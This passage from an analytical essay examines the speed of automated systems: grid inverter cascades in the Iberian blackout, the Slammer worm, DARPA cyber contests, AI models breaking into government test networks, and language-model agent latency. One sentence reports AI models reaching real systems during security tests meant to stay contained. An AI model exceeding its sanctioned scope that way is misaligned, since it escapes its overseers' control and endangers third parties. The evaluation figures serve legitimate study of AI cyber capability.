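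PJM compares the problem to its earlier experience with wind and solar inverters that disconnected during minor disturbances. It responded to those disconnections with voluntary guidelines in 2019, but now it wants binding rules. A proposal that PJM (2026) filed in November would require computing sites of 50 MW or more to stay connected through specified changes in voltage and frequency. The rules would take effect in January 2027, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply. NERC submitted a separate proposal the same month, as Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. According to Wharton, NERC's first standards won't include minimum requirements for staying connected, but these should follow in 2027.

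### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

The most serious recent case is the blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut off more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents its conclusions, and Bialek gives the exact times of the last disconnections:

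| Time | Seconds after first large loss | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | −57 to 0 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW; smaller wind and solar units lose 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | 0 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 19 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, losing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 20–21 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, losing 928 MW |
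| 12:33:19 | 22 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20.5 | 23.5 | The link to Morocco disconnects |
| 12:33:21.5 | 24.5 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24.0 | 27 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

High voltage drove this cascade. When a plant disconnected, less power flowed along the lines and the plant stopped absorbing reactive power. Both effects raised the voltage, which caused more plants to disconnect. Some plants had protective settings that disconnected them at voltages they should have been able to withstand.

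Spain's renewable plants made the problem worse because their controllers kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to output. A plant producing 100 MW might absorb 20 units of reactive power. If its output fell to 50 MW, it would absorb only 10 units, even if the voltage was already too high. The inverters could have adjusted their reactive power to steady the voltage, but Spanish rules at the time did not require this, so they did not respond to the voltage until it reached the level at which they disconnected. This limited automatic response contributed substantially to the cascade.

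POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that several large conventional generators, which were also meant to help control voltage, often failed to absorb or supply the required reactive power and faced no financial penalty for this. Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that could have lowered the voltage, but staff had to connect them by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of their capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

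Portugal offers a rough comparison. Its larger renewable plants help control voltage, and none of its generators disconnected before 12:33:18. But the voltage first rose sharply in southern Spain, so Portugal's plants didn't face the same conditions. The panel's simulations, which are better evidence, indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

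The emergency system was designed to balance supply and demand rather than control voltage, so it automatically disconnected customers when the frequency fell. According to Bialek, this raised the voltage further because those customers had been absorbing reactive power and keeping the lines loaded, but the blackout would have happened anyway. The official scale for grading grid incidents was also designed for slower events, and counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, notes that Spain's voltage was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds.

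### Did inverters start it by interacting?

In the half hour before the blackout, the grid went through two periods of oscillation. The first began at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes, with one swing every 1.6 seconds (0.63 hertz). Bialek attributes it to the controls of a renewable plant that the official reports don't name. POWER Magazine attributes it to unstable converters (the family of devices that includes inverters) in one area of southern Spain. The second began at 12:19 and lasted about three minutes, with one swing every 4.8 seconds (0.21 hertz). It followed a familiar pattern in which the rotors of generators in Spain and Portugal swing against those in eastern Europe.

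In *Modern system, modern rules*, Kritzinger (2026) focuses on the interaction between electronic controllers, writing that a feedback loop between them destabilised the system. That may describe the first oscillation accurately, although Kritzinger acknowledges that the panel could not fully establish which devices were involved. If the controls of a single plant drove the oscillation, as Bialek writes, it is not a clear example of many controllers reacting to one another.

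It goes too far as an account of the blackout itself. Both oscillations had died away about ten minutes before plants began to disconnect. They contributed through the response of the grid's operators, who stopped them by reducing exports, reconnecting lines and disconnecting some shunt reactors. These steps also raised the voltage. ENTSO-E's diagram of the causes likewise includes the oscillations through their effect on line loading. The sequence from the first oscillation to the blackout therefore included decisions by people who had several minutes to act, and only its last part was too fast for them.

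Bialek notes that the panel failed to find the cause of most of the disconnections between 12:33:17 and 12:33:18. Rooftop solar systems also switched off as the voltage rose, and grid operators could not see or control most of them. An unrecognised interaction between inverters may therefore have contributed, but the known failures of voltage control are enough to explain the cascade.

### Is a power grid a machine ecology?

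Grid controllers react to one another, but "coupled control system" is a more accurate name for them than "ecology". Unlike the trading programs that Johnson and colleagues describe, they don't compete, since an inverter gains nothing when another one fails. An inverter also responds to the same conditions in the same way until someone changes its settings, whereas a trading firm may change its program when rivals start to exploit it.

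The difference matters because fixed rules can be simulated. Engineers could in principle find most dangerous interactions in advance by combining models of all the devices on a grid. But they often have to work with sealed models that reproduce a device's behaviour without revealing its code, and the settings on site may not match the model. According to the POWER Magazine commentary, when planners in Texas doubt a data centre's settings, they assume that the site will disconnect if the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it won't return during the simulation. Bialek writes that engineers understand single inverters well but not the effects of connecting thousands of them. Better records and shared models would fill some of these gaps in knowledge. They would help less in a market, where traders have reasons to hide their strategies and keep changing them.

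Oscillations on power grids show no sign that interaction changes in kind once it becomes too fast for people. Replacing rotors with inverters has brought new kinds of oscillation, and Bialek warns that remedies for the older kind may not work on them. But the new oscillations range from less than one swing a second to dozens, with no apparent boundary near human response time. The switch to inverters replaced the physics of heavy machines with software, but rotors already reacted to disturbances faster than any person could.

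Competition does affect the grid, but more slowly. Plant owners compete to sell electricity, and according to POWER Magazine, one weakness the blackout exposed was that market schedules make plants change their output quickly. Manufacturers also compete, and a successful design can spread to thousands of sites. The term "ecology" describes these firms and their products over several years better than it describes the controllers over a few milliseconds.

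## How fast is conflict between automated systems in computer networks?

The programs that attack and defend computer networks compete with each other, unlike the controllers on a power grid. Each side has reason to change its methods when the other adapts, so a network under attack is closer to a machine ecology than a power grid is.

Steps in this conflict can take anywhere from milliseconds to weeks. An attack can spread between machines in seconds, but an automated system usually needs minutes to days to find a new weakness in software or a way into a particular company. Defensive software can block a familiar attack in milliseconds, but organisations often take weeks to repair the weakness that the attack relies on.

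### How fast can an attack spread?

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. The number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003).

Each copy of Slammer tried internet addresses at random. Early on, nearly every vulnerable machine it reached was a new victim, so the number of copies doubled at a steady rate. Later, most of those machines already had the worm and growth slowed. This pattern is called logistic growth:

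dI/dt = r × I × (1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines, N is the number of vulnerable ones, and r is the early growth rate. While I is small, the bracket is close to 1, so the number of infected machines doubles every ln(2)/r seconds. Once half the vulnerable machines are infected, each copy of the worm infects new machines at half its original rate.

If the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds without slowing, the worm would spread from one machine to 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or 2 minutes 18 seconds. If only 75,000 machines are vulnerable, the worm would infect half of them in that time and 90% in about 2 minutes 45 seconds, according to the logistic formula.

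Figures in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a longer analysis by the same researchers, allow a rough check of the doubling time. Early on, each copy made about 4,000 attempts a second on average. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion possible addresses, about one attempt in 57,000 would succeed. Each copy would therefore find a victim about every 14 seconds, and the number of copies would double about every ten seconds. The measured doubling time was slightly shorter, perhaps because more than 75,000 machines were vulnerable. Moore and colleagues think the true number of infections may have been considerably higher.

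Slammer's spread followed the logistic curve closely until the worm began to overload the networks it was using. After about three minutes, its copies were together making 55 million attempts a second, and the rate levelled off. At the early average rate per copy, 75,000 copies would have made 300 million. At 55 million, a given address receives an attempt about every 78 seconds, so the worm would need another three minutes to reach 90% of the machines it had missed. That fits the observation that Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A more exact time isn't known because mistakes in the worm's code and gaps in the monitoring hid some of the infections.

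People reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. But the worm had infected almost every machine it could long before the first sites blocked it. Blocking relieved the overloaded networks, which had disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call centre, but it did not limit the spread. The time to prevent infections was months earlier, when Microsoft released a patch for the vulnerability.

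An earlier worm, Code Red, gave people much more time to respond. It infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, but its numbers doubled only every 37 minutes. At that rate, one copy takes about 11 hours to become 359,000. Code Red was slower than Slammer because it had to wait for a reply from each address it tried, and Slammer did not. Slammer spread much too fast for people to respond, but it was not much of a machine ecology, because its copies reacted to nothing and affected one another only by using up the same network capacity.

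*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002), by Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, predicted very fast worms the year before Slammer, which all three later helped analyse. It described a "Warhol worm", named after Andy Warhol's remark about 15 minutes of fame, that could attack most vulnerable machines in well under an hour, possibly in less than 15 minutes. Bradner (2003) wrote that Slammer had shown even this prediction to be too conservative. That criticism is a little harsh, because Slammer's ten-minute spread was within the range they gave.

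### Why such worms became rarer

Worms that spread within ten minutes, as Slammer did, did not become common, partly because far fewer computers now accept unexpected messages from unknown senders. Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default in 2004, home routers hide the machines behind them, and automatic updates fix many weaknesses before attackers can use them. Criminals also found that break-ins that went unnoticed were more profitable than worms that attracted attention.

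Hiding machines from a worm slows its spread and reduces the number it can infect. A worm that tries addresses at random spreads at a rate proportional to the number of vulnerable machines it can reach. If firewalls had hidden 99 out of every 100 machines from Slammer, its doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to about 14 minutes. It would have needed more than two hours to reach the remaining 750 vulnerable machines, long enough for people to intervene.

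Large outbreaks still happen, such as the WannaCry worm, which reached more than 200,000 computers in May 2017. But WannaCry took hours to spread, and a security researcher found a way to stop most of it on the first day. Moore and colleagues warned that Slammer's speed was not peculiar to the one weakness it exploited. A similar worm is still possible, but it would need a weakness that is common, reachable from the internet and quick to exploit.

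### How fast can machines find and fix weaknesses?

The nearest thing to a machine ecology in computer security was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven automated systems competed for nearly 100 rounds of several minutes each, with no human help. Each system ran copies of the same programs. It had to keep them working, find and repair their flaws, and show that it could exploit the same flaws in its rivals' copies.

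The winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042 points and earned its developers $2 million. Xandra came second with 262,036. Speed helped, but acting quickly was not always best. A system lost points when it installed a repair, because the program went offline for a round, and it also lost points if the repair made the program slower. It could therefore gain by leaving a flaw alone if no rival was likely to find it. Systems could also inspect their rivals' repairs, then copy them or search them for new flaws.

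These systems competed, adapted and reacted to one another, but the contest was played in rounds, which limited the pace of their interactions to minutes. The programs also ran on a simplified operating system built for the contest, which made them easier to analyse than ordinary software. Mayhem finished last when it played against human teams a few days later.

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), used real software and added language models. Seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) compares the final with the semifinal a year earlier:

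| | August 2024 semifinal | August 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Share of planted flaws repaired | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied repairs for 11 of them. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair. Computing and language-model fees for the final came to about $359,000, or about $152 per successful task, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A task could be as small as proving that one flaw existed or assessing one report of a flaw, so $152 is not the cost of a complete repair.

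The 54 flaws are also the combined total for all seven teams, so a single system may have found far fewer. The average of 45 minutes leaves out the 20 planted flaws that nobody repaired, which were probably the harder ones. *SoK* (2026), a systematic review of the contest, reports a gap between what the techniques could do in principle and how well the systems performed.

Speed did not guarantee a win, because teams lost points for incorrect repairs. Team Atlanta took the first prize of $4 million. The security company Trail of Bits (2025) came second and thinks that accuracy decided its place. Its system spent $39,600 in total, or $181 per point, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025*.

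Semiconductor Engineering compares the 45-minute repairs with those of ordinary organisations, which take a median of 35 days to fix critical flaws in web applications and about 61 days on machines exposed to the internet. Attackers start to exploit a flaw after about five days on average. On these figures, the contest systems were about a thousand times faster than a typical organisation, but the figures cover different work. A contest system only had to write a repair that passed the organisers' tests. An organisation also has to learn that a repair exists, check that it doesn't break anything else, and install it on all the affected machines, often when few people are using them.

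Writing repairs faster therefore won't cut most of those 35 days unless testing and installation speed up too. Unlike the 2016 systems, those in AIxCC didn't attack one another, so the contest shows how quickly machines can repair software but not how an automated conflict would unfold.

### AI attacks in 2026

Finding flaws has since become much cheaper. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test in which seven generally available AI models looked for one critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages. One found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Eight months earlier, the best model had spent 25 hours and $350 without finding it. Xint sells this kind of testing, and a single flaw can't establish a general rate, but the direction of change is consistent with evidence from governments.

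Breaking into a whole network takes longer, because an attacker has to get from one machine to the next. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simulated company networks. Its hardest, called Zero Energy, took five months to build and has strong defences. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

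| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models solved Zero Energy, one of the AI Security Institute's test networks, without human help. Unlike in its earlier test networks, the institute had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute describes a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network.

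These runs are slow compared with stock market trading. At the median time, an attack that began at six in the evening would finish at about half past nine the next morning. An alert security team would have had hours to notice it. The test had no such team, so it doesn't show whether one would have succeeded or how the model would have responded to being blocked. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

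A separate evaluation suggests that models often fail on harder targets. In tests on real systems by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. That definition doesn't depend on speed, so a model that takes a week to carry out such an attack could qualify.

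Attackers outside the laboratory are also using AI agents. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, reported in November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, many of the attackers use automated tools originally designed to test an organisation's own defences. The tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn at once from failed attempts and cost little to run. They can now find a forgotten password or key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

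None of the weaknesses involved were new, and the NCSC says good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. The tools are also easy to detect because they generate so much activity, though future ones may be stealthier. Human attackers still choose the targets and aims, but they can now exploit careless mistakes sooner.

Three weeks before that warning, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had described a surge in the number of flaws being found and repaired. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI to find old, unrepaired flaws rather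 than to exploit newly discovered ones. In that case, organisations that repair flaws slowly are most at risk, even if their attackers are not especially fast.

### Why automated defence is harder

Automating the response seems natural when attacks take minutes. Moore and colleagues argued for this in 2003, after the Slammer worm, because administrators could not respond to such fast attacks. But they also recognised that Slammer was unusually easy to block, because its traffic looked distinctive and used a channel that few other programs needed. If it had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm.

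David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, makes a broader version of this argument in a September 2026 post, described in Martin's (2026) *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacking program can easily detect whether it has got in, but defenders often have no such signal of success, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an undetected intruder.

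Mistakes also do more harm to the defender than to the attacker. An attacker loses little when an attack fails, and the program can try again. A defensive program acts on the live systems it is supposed to protect, so a bad firewall rule can shut down the business as thoroughly as an attack would. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action, which gives up much of the speed of automation.

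That conclusion is too broad to cover routine defences. Spam filters and antivirus programs have blocked messages and files for decades without human approval, and the occasional wrongly blocked email does little damage. The conclusion is more convincing for actions that affect many machines at once and are hard to undo.

The American company CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows, watches for signs of attack, and regularly receives small files describing new threats. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file with a fault that made Windows crash. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. Many of the computers crashed again whenever they restarted, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair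 them by hand.

The CrowdStrike update, which involved no attacker, disabled more than 100 times as many machines as Slammer is known to have infected. CrowdStrike had a trusted connection to all of them, whereas Slammer had to find vulnerable machines by chance. The company sent such files to all its customers at once to protect them quickly from new threats. It has since released them in stages, starting with a small group of machines. This delays protection for the rest but gives people a chance to stop a bad update.

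The computers crashed together because they were set up alike, not because they reacted to one another. The solar plants and data centres failed together for the same reason. Using the same defence on every computer makes it easy to update quickly, but it also means the defence can fail everywhere at once.

### Do attackers' and defenders' machines react to each other within seconds?

Simple exchanges between attacking and defending software can happen faster than people can respond. A firewall can block an attacking program within milliseconds, and the program can try another approach almost immediately. But most firewalls apply rules that someone has already set. For the exchange to become an ecology, the defender's software would have to work out a new response when the attacker's software changed its approach, and the attacker's software would have to adapt again. No one has published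 records of a long exchange of this kind on a real network at sub-second speed.

AI agents are usually too slow for ultrafast conflict. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes tests by Alias Robotics in which one of the company's own AI models took three to five minutes to do the initial work of securing a network, while a larger model took four to 15 minutes. Even these times, which come from a company promoting its product, are hundreds of times longer than a human response. Agents are slow because they need many replies from a language model to complete a task, and each reply takes seconds.

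Governments expect the pace to increase. According to Futurescot, the NCSC envisages "red" agents that search for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain intrusions at machine speed. Britain is building a system of this kind, called Cyber Shield. However, Martin reports that Chismon does not think agentic defence is ready to rely on yet, and that making its actions safe enough is still an unsolved problem.

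The times in this field vary so widely that a single figure for "machine speed" would be misleading:

| Event | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Number of Slammer infections doubles | 8.5 seconds |
| Slammer reaches 90% of vulnerable machines | under 10 minutes |
| AI agent carries out initial work to secure a test network | 3–15 minutes |
| AI model finds one serious browser flaw | 13 minutes |
| Contest system writes a repair | 45 minutes |
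| CrowdStrike withdraws its faulty file | 78 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra breaks into Zero Energy, median | 15.4 hours |
| Attackers begin to exploit a flaw, average | 5 days |
| Organisation repairs a critical web flaw, median | 35 days |

Only the first of these is close to human response time. Most of the others are about as long as intervention time or much longer, so people could in principle act before the event ended. They often fail to because they don't know it is happening.

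Criminal break-ins span a similar range of speeds. CrowdStrike reported that in 2024, intruders took 48 minutes on average to get from the first machine they entered to another one. The fastest took 51 seconds. A security analyst who is already watching might stop an intruder within 48 minutes, but hardly anyone could diagnose an unfamiliar alarm and act on it in 51 seconds.

### Could there be a "flash war"?

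Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, used the 2010 Flash Crash to argue that automated weapons could start or escalate a war by accident, which he calls a "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018). Suppose two rival countries let their systems respond to threats without human approval. One side's program misclassifies an unusual event as an attack and strikes back. The other side's program detects this real attack and responds, and the exchange grows before either government understands how it began.

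An exchange can limit such a spiral by pausing trading, as in 2010. Enemies have no shared authority that could pause a war, and neither side would want to switch off its defences first. This difference is the most persuasive part of the comparison between markets and war, because it doesn't depend on whether interactions between machines have distinct statistical patterns.

The comparison with market crashes is also weaker because one round of selling can feed the next, while most automated network defences limit further conflict. A program that blocks a connection or isolates an infected computer leaves the attacker with fewer options and doesn't damage the attacker's own systems. Each such response triggers fewer than one further event on average, so the exchange dies out. A flash war on computer networks would require defences that automatically strike back at whoever seems to be responsible.

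Striking back is also harder to automate than blocking, because attackers usually work through other people's computers. A program that retaliated within seconds would often hit a bystander's computer. That gives governments a practical reason to keep people involved. If they didn't, such a mistake could bring a third country into the conflict.

The long duration of most intrusions is some evidence against a flash war, but attackers spend most of that time finding a way in. A government could spend months gaining access to a rival's power grid or communications and then do the damage in seconds. If both sides had gained access before a crisis began, average break-in times for criminals would be a poor guide to how fast the two could attack each other.

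The first false signal could also come from an accident. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests that were meant to stay contained. No one retaliated, and the targets had time to investigate. During a military crisis, an automated defence might have treated the same activity as an enemy attack.

For now, organisations have more to gain from shortening their own delays than from trying to match an attacker's reaction time. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Installing patches in one day instead of 35 would remove most of the time attackers have to exploit known weaknesses, without letting a program act alone during an attack.

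## Will language-model agents interact at machine speed?

AI agents of the kind that broke into Zero Energy are language models that choose actions and carry them out through other software. Each reply takes seconds, so groups of these agents have so far interacted much more slowly than trading programs or inverters.

Agents could reach machine speed in three ways. The models could become fast enough to act before people can respond. They could write or steer conventional programs that act for them. Or each agent could stay slow, but so many could act at once that people could not follow them.

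### How long does one decision take?

Language models write in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. The latency of one decision is roughly

L = F + n/s + D

Here F is the time to first token, which the model spends reading its instructions and data. The model then writes n tokens at s tokens per second. D is the delay added by the network and by any tools the agent uses, such as a database search.

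A model takes 4 seconds to write a decision of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, at 50 tokens per second, and 0.1 seconds at 2,000. At the faster speed, it would finish before a person noticed a flash of light. But if F and D add half a second in total, the times become 4.5 and 0.6 seconds, so writing 40 times faster makes the decision only 7.5 times faster. The shorter time is then about as long as a person needs to choose between two buttons.

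Many models also reason in text before they answer, which can take thousands of tokens. The delays also add up over the many replies that a task needs:

| Task | At 50 tokens per second | At 2,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Write a 200-token decision | 4 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| The same, with 0.5 seconds of other delays | 4.5 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| The same, after 5,000 tokens of reasoning | 104.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
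| Twenty such decisions in a row | 35 minutes | 62 seconds |

Tests on whole tasks show the effect of the other delays. The chip company Cerebras runs a fast version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that writes up to 14 times as fast as the standard one. On a set of professional tasks, it completed the work only 5.6 times as fast, according to Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*. If it always wrote exactly 14 times as fast, about 12% of the standard version's time must have gone to something other than writing. Even a model that wrote instantly would then be less than nine times as fast as the standard version.

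### How fast are models in late 2026?

The fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 750 tokens per second, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), which implies about 54 for the standard version. Er's comparison with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 implies about 68 for that model. Ordinary chips are slow at generating text because they have to repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from separate memory. Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate that hold the parameters on the chip itself.

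Smaller models are even faster. Hart (2026), in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*, reports that Google's Gemma 4 31B generates up to 3,431 tokens per second on specialised Groq chips and produces its first token in less than 10 milliseconds.

Most language models produce one token after another, but a diffusion model drafts a whole block of text and then refines all of it in parallel, which lets it reach high speeds on ordinary chips. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, works on blocks of 256 tokens and writes about 1,500 tokens per second on a single Nvidia chip, according to Thakoor (2026), in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. Mercury 3, which the start-up Inception released in October, writes 1,068 tokens per second. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, reports that Inception's chief executive calls the model "almost instant". Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* rates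 its quality as equal to or better than that of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two models designed for speed.

| Model | Tokens per second | Time to write 200 tokens | Time to write 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 3.7 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 68 | 2.9 seconds | 73 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast version | up to 750 | 0.27 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
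| Mercury 3 | 1,068 | 0.19 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| DiffusionGemma | about 1,500 | 0.13 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq chips | up to 3,431 | 0.06 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

These times exclude network delay and the wait for the first token. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) measured complete response times over the internet in September and October 2026. The median was 2.35 seconds for GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning setting and 2.13 seconds for the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra at a similar setting. Jev, a commercial model that only chooses between given options, took 0.23 seconds. A person takes about as long to press a button after seeing a flash, but in that time Jev had to read a set of rules and answer six or seven questions about a changing situation.

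Some language models can already respond faster than people. The most capable models still take seconds, but people need far longer than that to intervene.

### Does a faster model make better decisions?

A fast answer is useful only if it is good enough. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this trade-off between speed and quality with models of different sizes from the same family. They also stored some of the models' numbers less precisely, which makes a model faster but less accurate.

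One test was a trading simulation based on a day of price data for Nvidia and Amazon shares. When a trading opportunity appeared, every model saw the same information, and those that responded sooner got better prices. The six best results were:

| Model size, in billions of parameters | Latency in milliseconds | Return over the day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 713 | 26.5% |
| 14 | 801 | 23.1% |
| 14 | 1,302 | 17.2% |
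| 7 | 619 | −3.3% |
| 7 | 386 | −7.3% |
| 7 | 394 | −12.9% |

Speed helped the larger model up to a point. Simplifying it further to reach 623 milliseconds cut its return to 12.9%, and at 558 milliseconds it earned nothing because its output was unusable. The smaller model lost money at every speed listed, and its two faster versions lost more than the slowest.

The simulation is weak evidence about real high-frequency trading. The simulated day was 5 August 2024, when share prices fell sharply around the world, and faster models had an advantage because of a rule that Kang and colleagues wrote into the simulation. They note that other traders close such price gaps within milliseconds. The best model took 713 milliseconds, about 25,000 times as long as the fastest reaction in the London data from 2015, so conventional programs would have taken most of these opportunities first.

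In the other test, models fought each other in the video game *Street Fighter*. A small model with a latency of 195 milliseconds did best, and an even smaller one with a latency of 142 milliseconds did worse. The game allows only about five actions a second, so there was little to gain from responding in less than 200 milliseconds. These models did react to each other as fast as people respond, although each match had only two models and the game needs little strategy.

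Lin and Wang measured how much accuracy models lose by answering late in more practical tasks. In one, a model decides whether a call centre should pause its recording while a customer reads out card details. The application keeps following the model's last answer until a new one arrives, so a correct answer becomes wrong if the situation changes while the model is working. If the right decision changes every five seconds, a model that takes 2.35 seconds to answer is right at most 53% of the time, even if it never makes a mistake. A model that takes 0.23 seconds could be right up to 95% of the time.

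GPT-6 Astra gave the right answer 99.9% of the time when delay didn't count. When delay counted, the decision in effect was correct only 49.5% of the time, averaged over conditions in which new information arrived every half-second to every eight seconds. Jev's accuracy fell much less, from 62.4% to 58.5%. When updates came eight seconds apart, GPT-6 Astra was correct 87.5% of the time and Jev 61.6%.

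The best result, 69.5%, came from combining a fast model with a slow one that corrected it. Lin and Wang calculated this from separate recordings, without running the two models together. But with updates every second, letting a slow model's answers replace newer ones from Jev made the pair less accurate than Jev alone.

These results suggest that agents won't all become as fast as possible. Where the situation changes only every few minutes, developers have good reason to give the model time to reason. Machine-speed interaction is more likely where events already move quickly and modest judgement is enough, or where a fast model can act first and a slower one can correct it.

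In Lin and Wang's tests, the models' decisions did not affect what happened next. If several agents responded to one another, each agent's action would change the situation the others faced. If some agents acted faster, the right decision would change more often, and slower agents would be at a greater disadvantage. This could create a race like the one between trading firms, but neither study tested for one.

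### Slow models that write fast programs

A slow language model can take part in fast interaction by writing the programs that interact. For example, it can take ten minutes to write a trading program that then reacts in microseconds. The model's latency affects how long it takes to create or change the program, not how quickly the program acts, so this route doesn't require faster models.

People already write programs that act faster than people can. If language models wrote these programs instead, the programs would interact at the same speed but could adapt more quickly. Suppose one firm's trading program starts losing money because a rival has learned to predict it. A team of programmers might take days to find the problem, rewrite the program and test it. If a model could do this in ten minutes and the rival used one too, the strategies in a market could change many times in a day,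 and much of what someone learned about the market in the morning might no longer hold by the afternoon.

A model could also steer a program while it runs, for example by reading the news and telling the program whether to buy, sell or stop. The program would keep following the last instruction while the model worked on the next. If that took two seconds, a program that acts every 10 microseconds could send 200,000 orders under an outdated instruction. Lin and Wang measured the same problem, but with far fewer actions taken before each correction.

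Trading firms appear to use language models to help with software. OpenAI quotes an employee of Jane Street, a large trading firm, who says that the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol helps developers work with more focus. The employee doesn't say in the quotation whether those developers write trading programs. Outsiders would find it hard to tell from an exchange's records whether a person or a model wrote a trading program, because it would send the same kinds of orders either way.

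### Thousands of slow agents at once

Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had worked for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That adds up to 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work by a single agent.

No one person could have read everything the agents wrote as they wrote it. If each agent had written 50 tokens a second without a break, together they would have produced about 375,000 words a second. Keeping up would have taken 90,000 people, each reading 250 words a minute. The agents must have spent some of their time waiting for tools and for one another, but even a hundredth of that output would have taken 900 people to read.

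Running more agents at once increases the volume of activity, but it doesn't speed up a chain of reactions, because each agent in the chain has to wait for the previous reply. If each reply takes four seconds, a chain of 100 takes almost seven minutes.

News or an error can spread quickly through a large group of agents, even if each agent is slow, because each can pass it to several others. If every agent takes four seconds and tells ten others, a message from one agent can reach 10,000 in four steps, or 16 seconds. An attentive person could press a stop button in that time, but hardly anyone could work out what had gone wrong.

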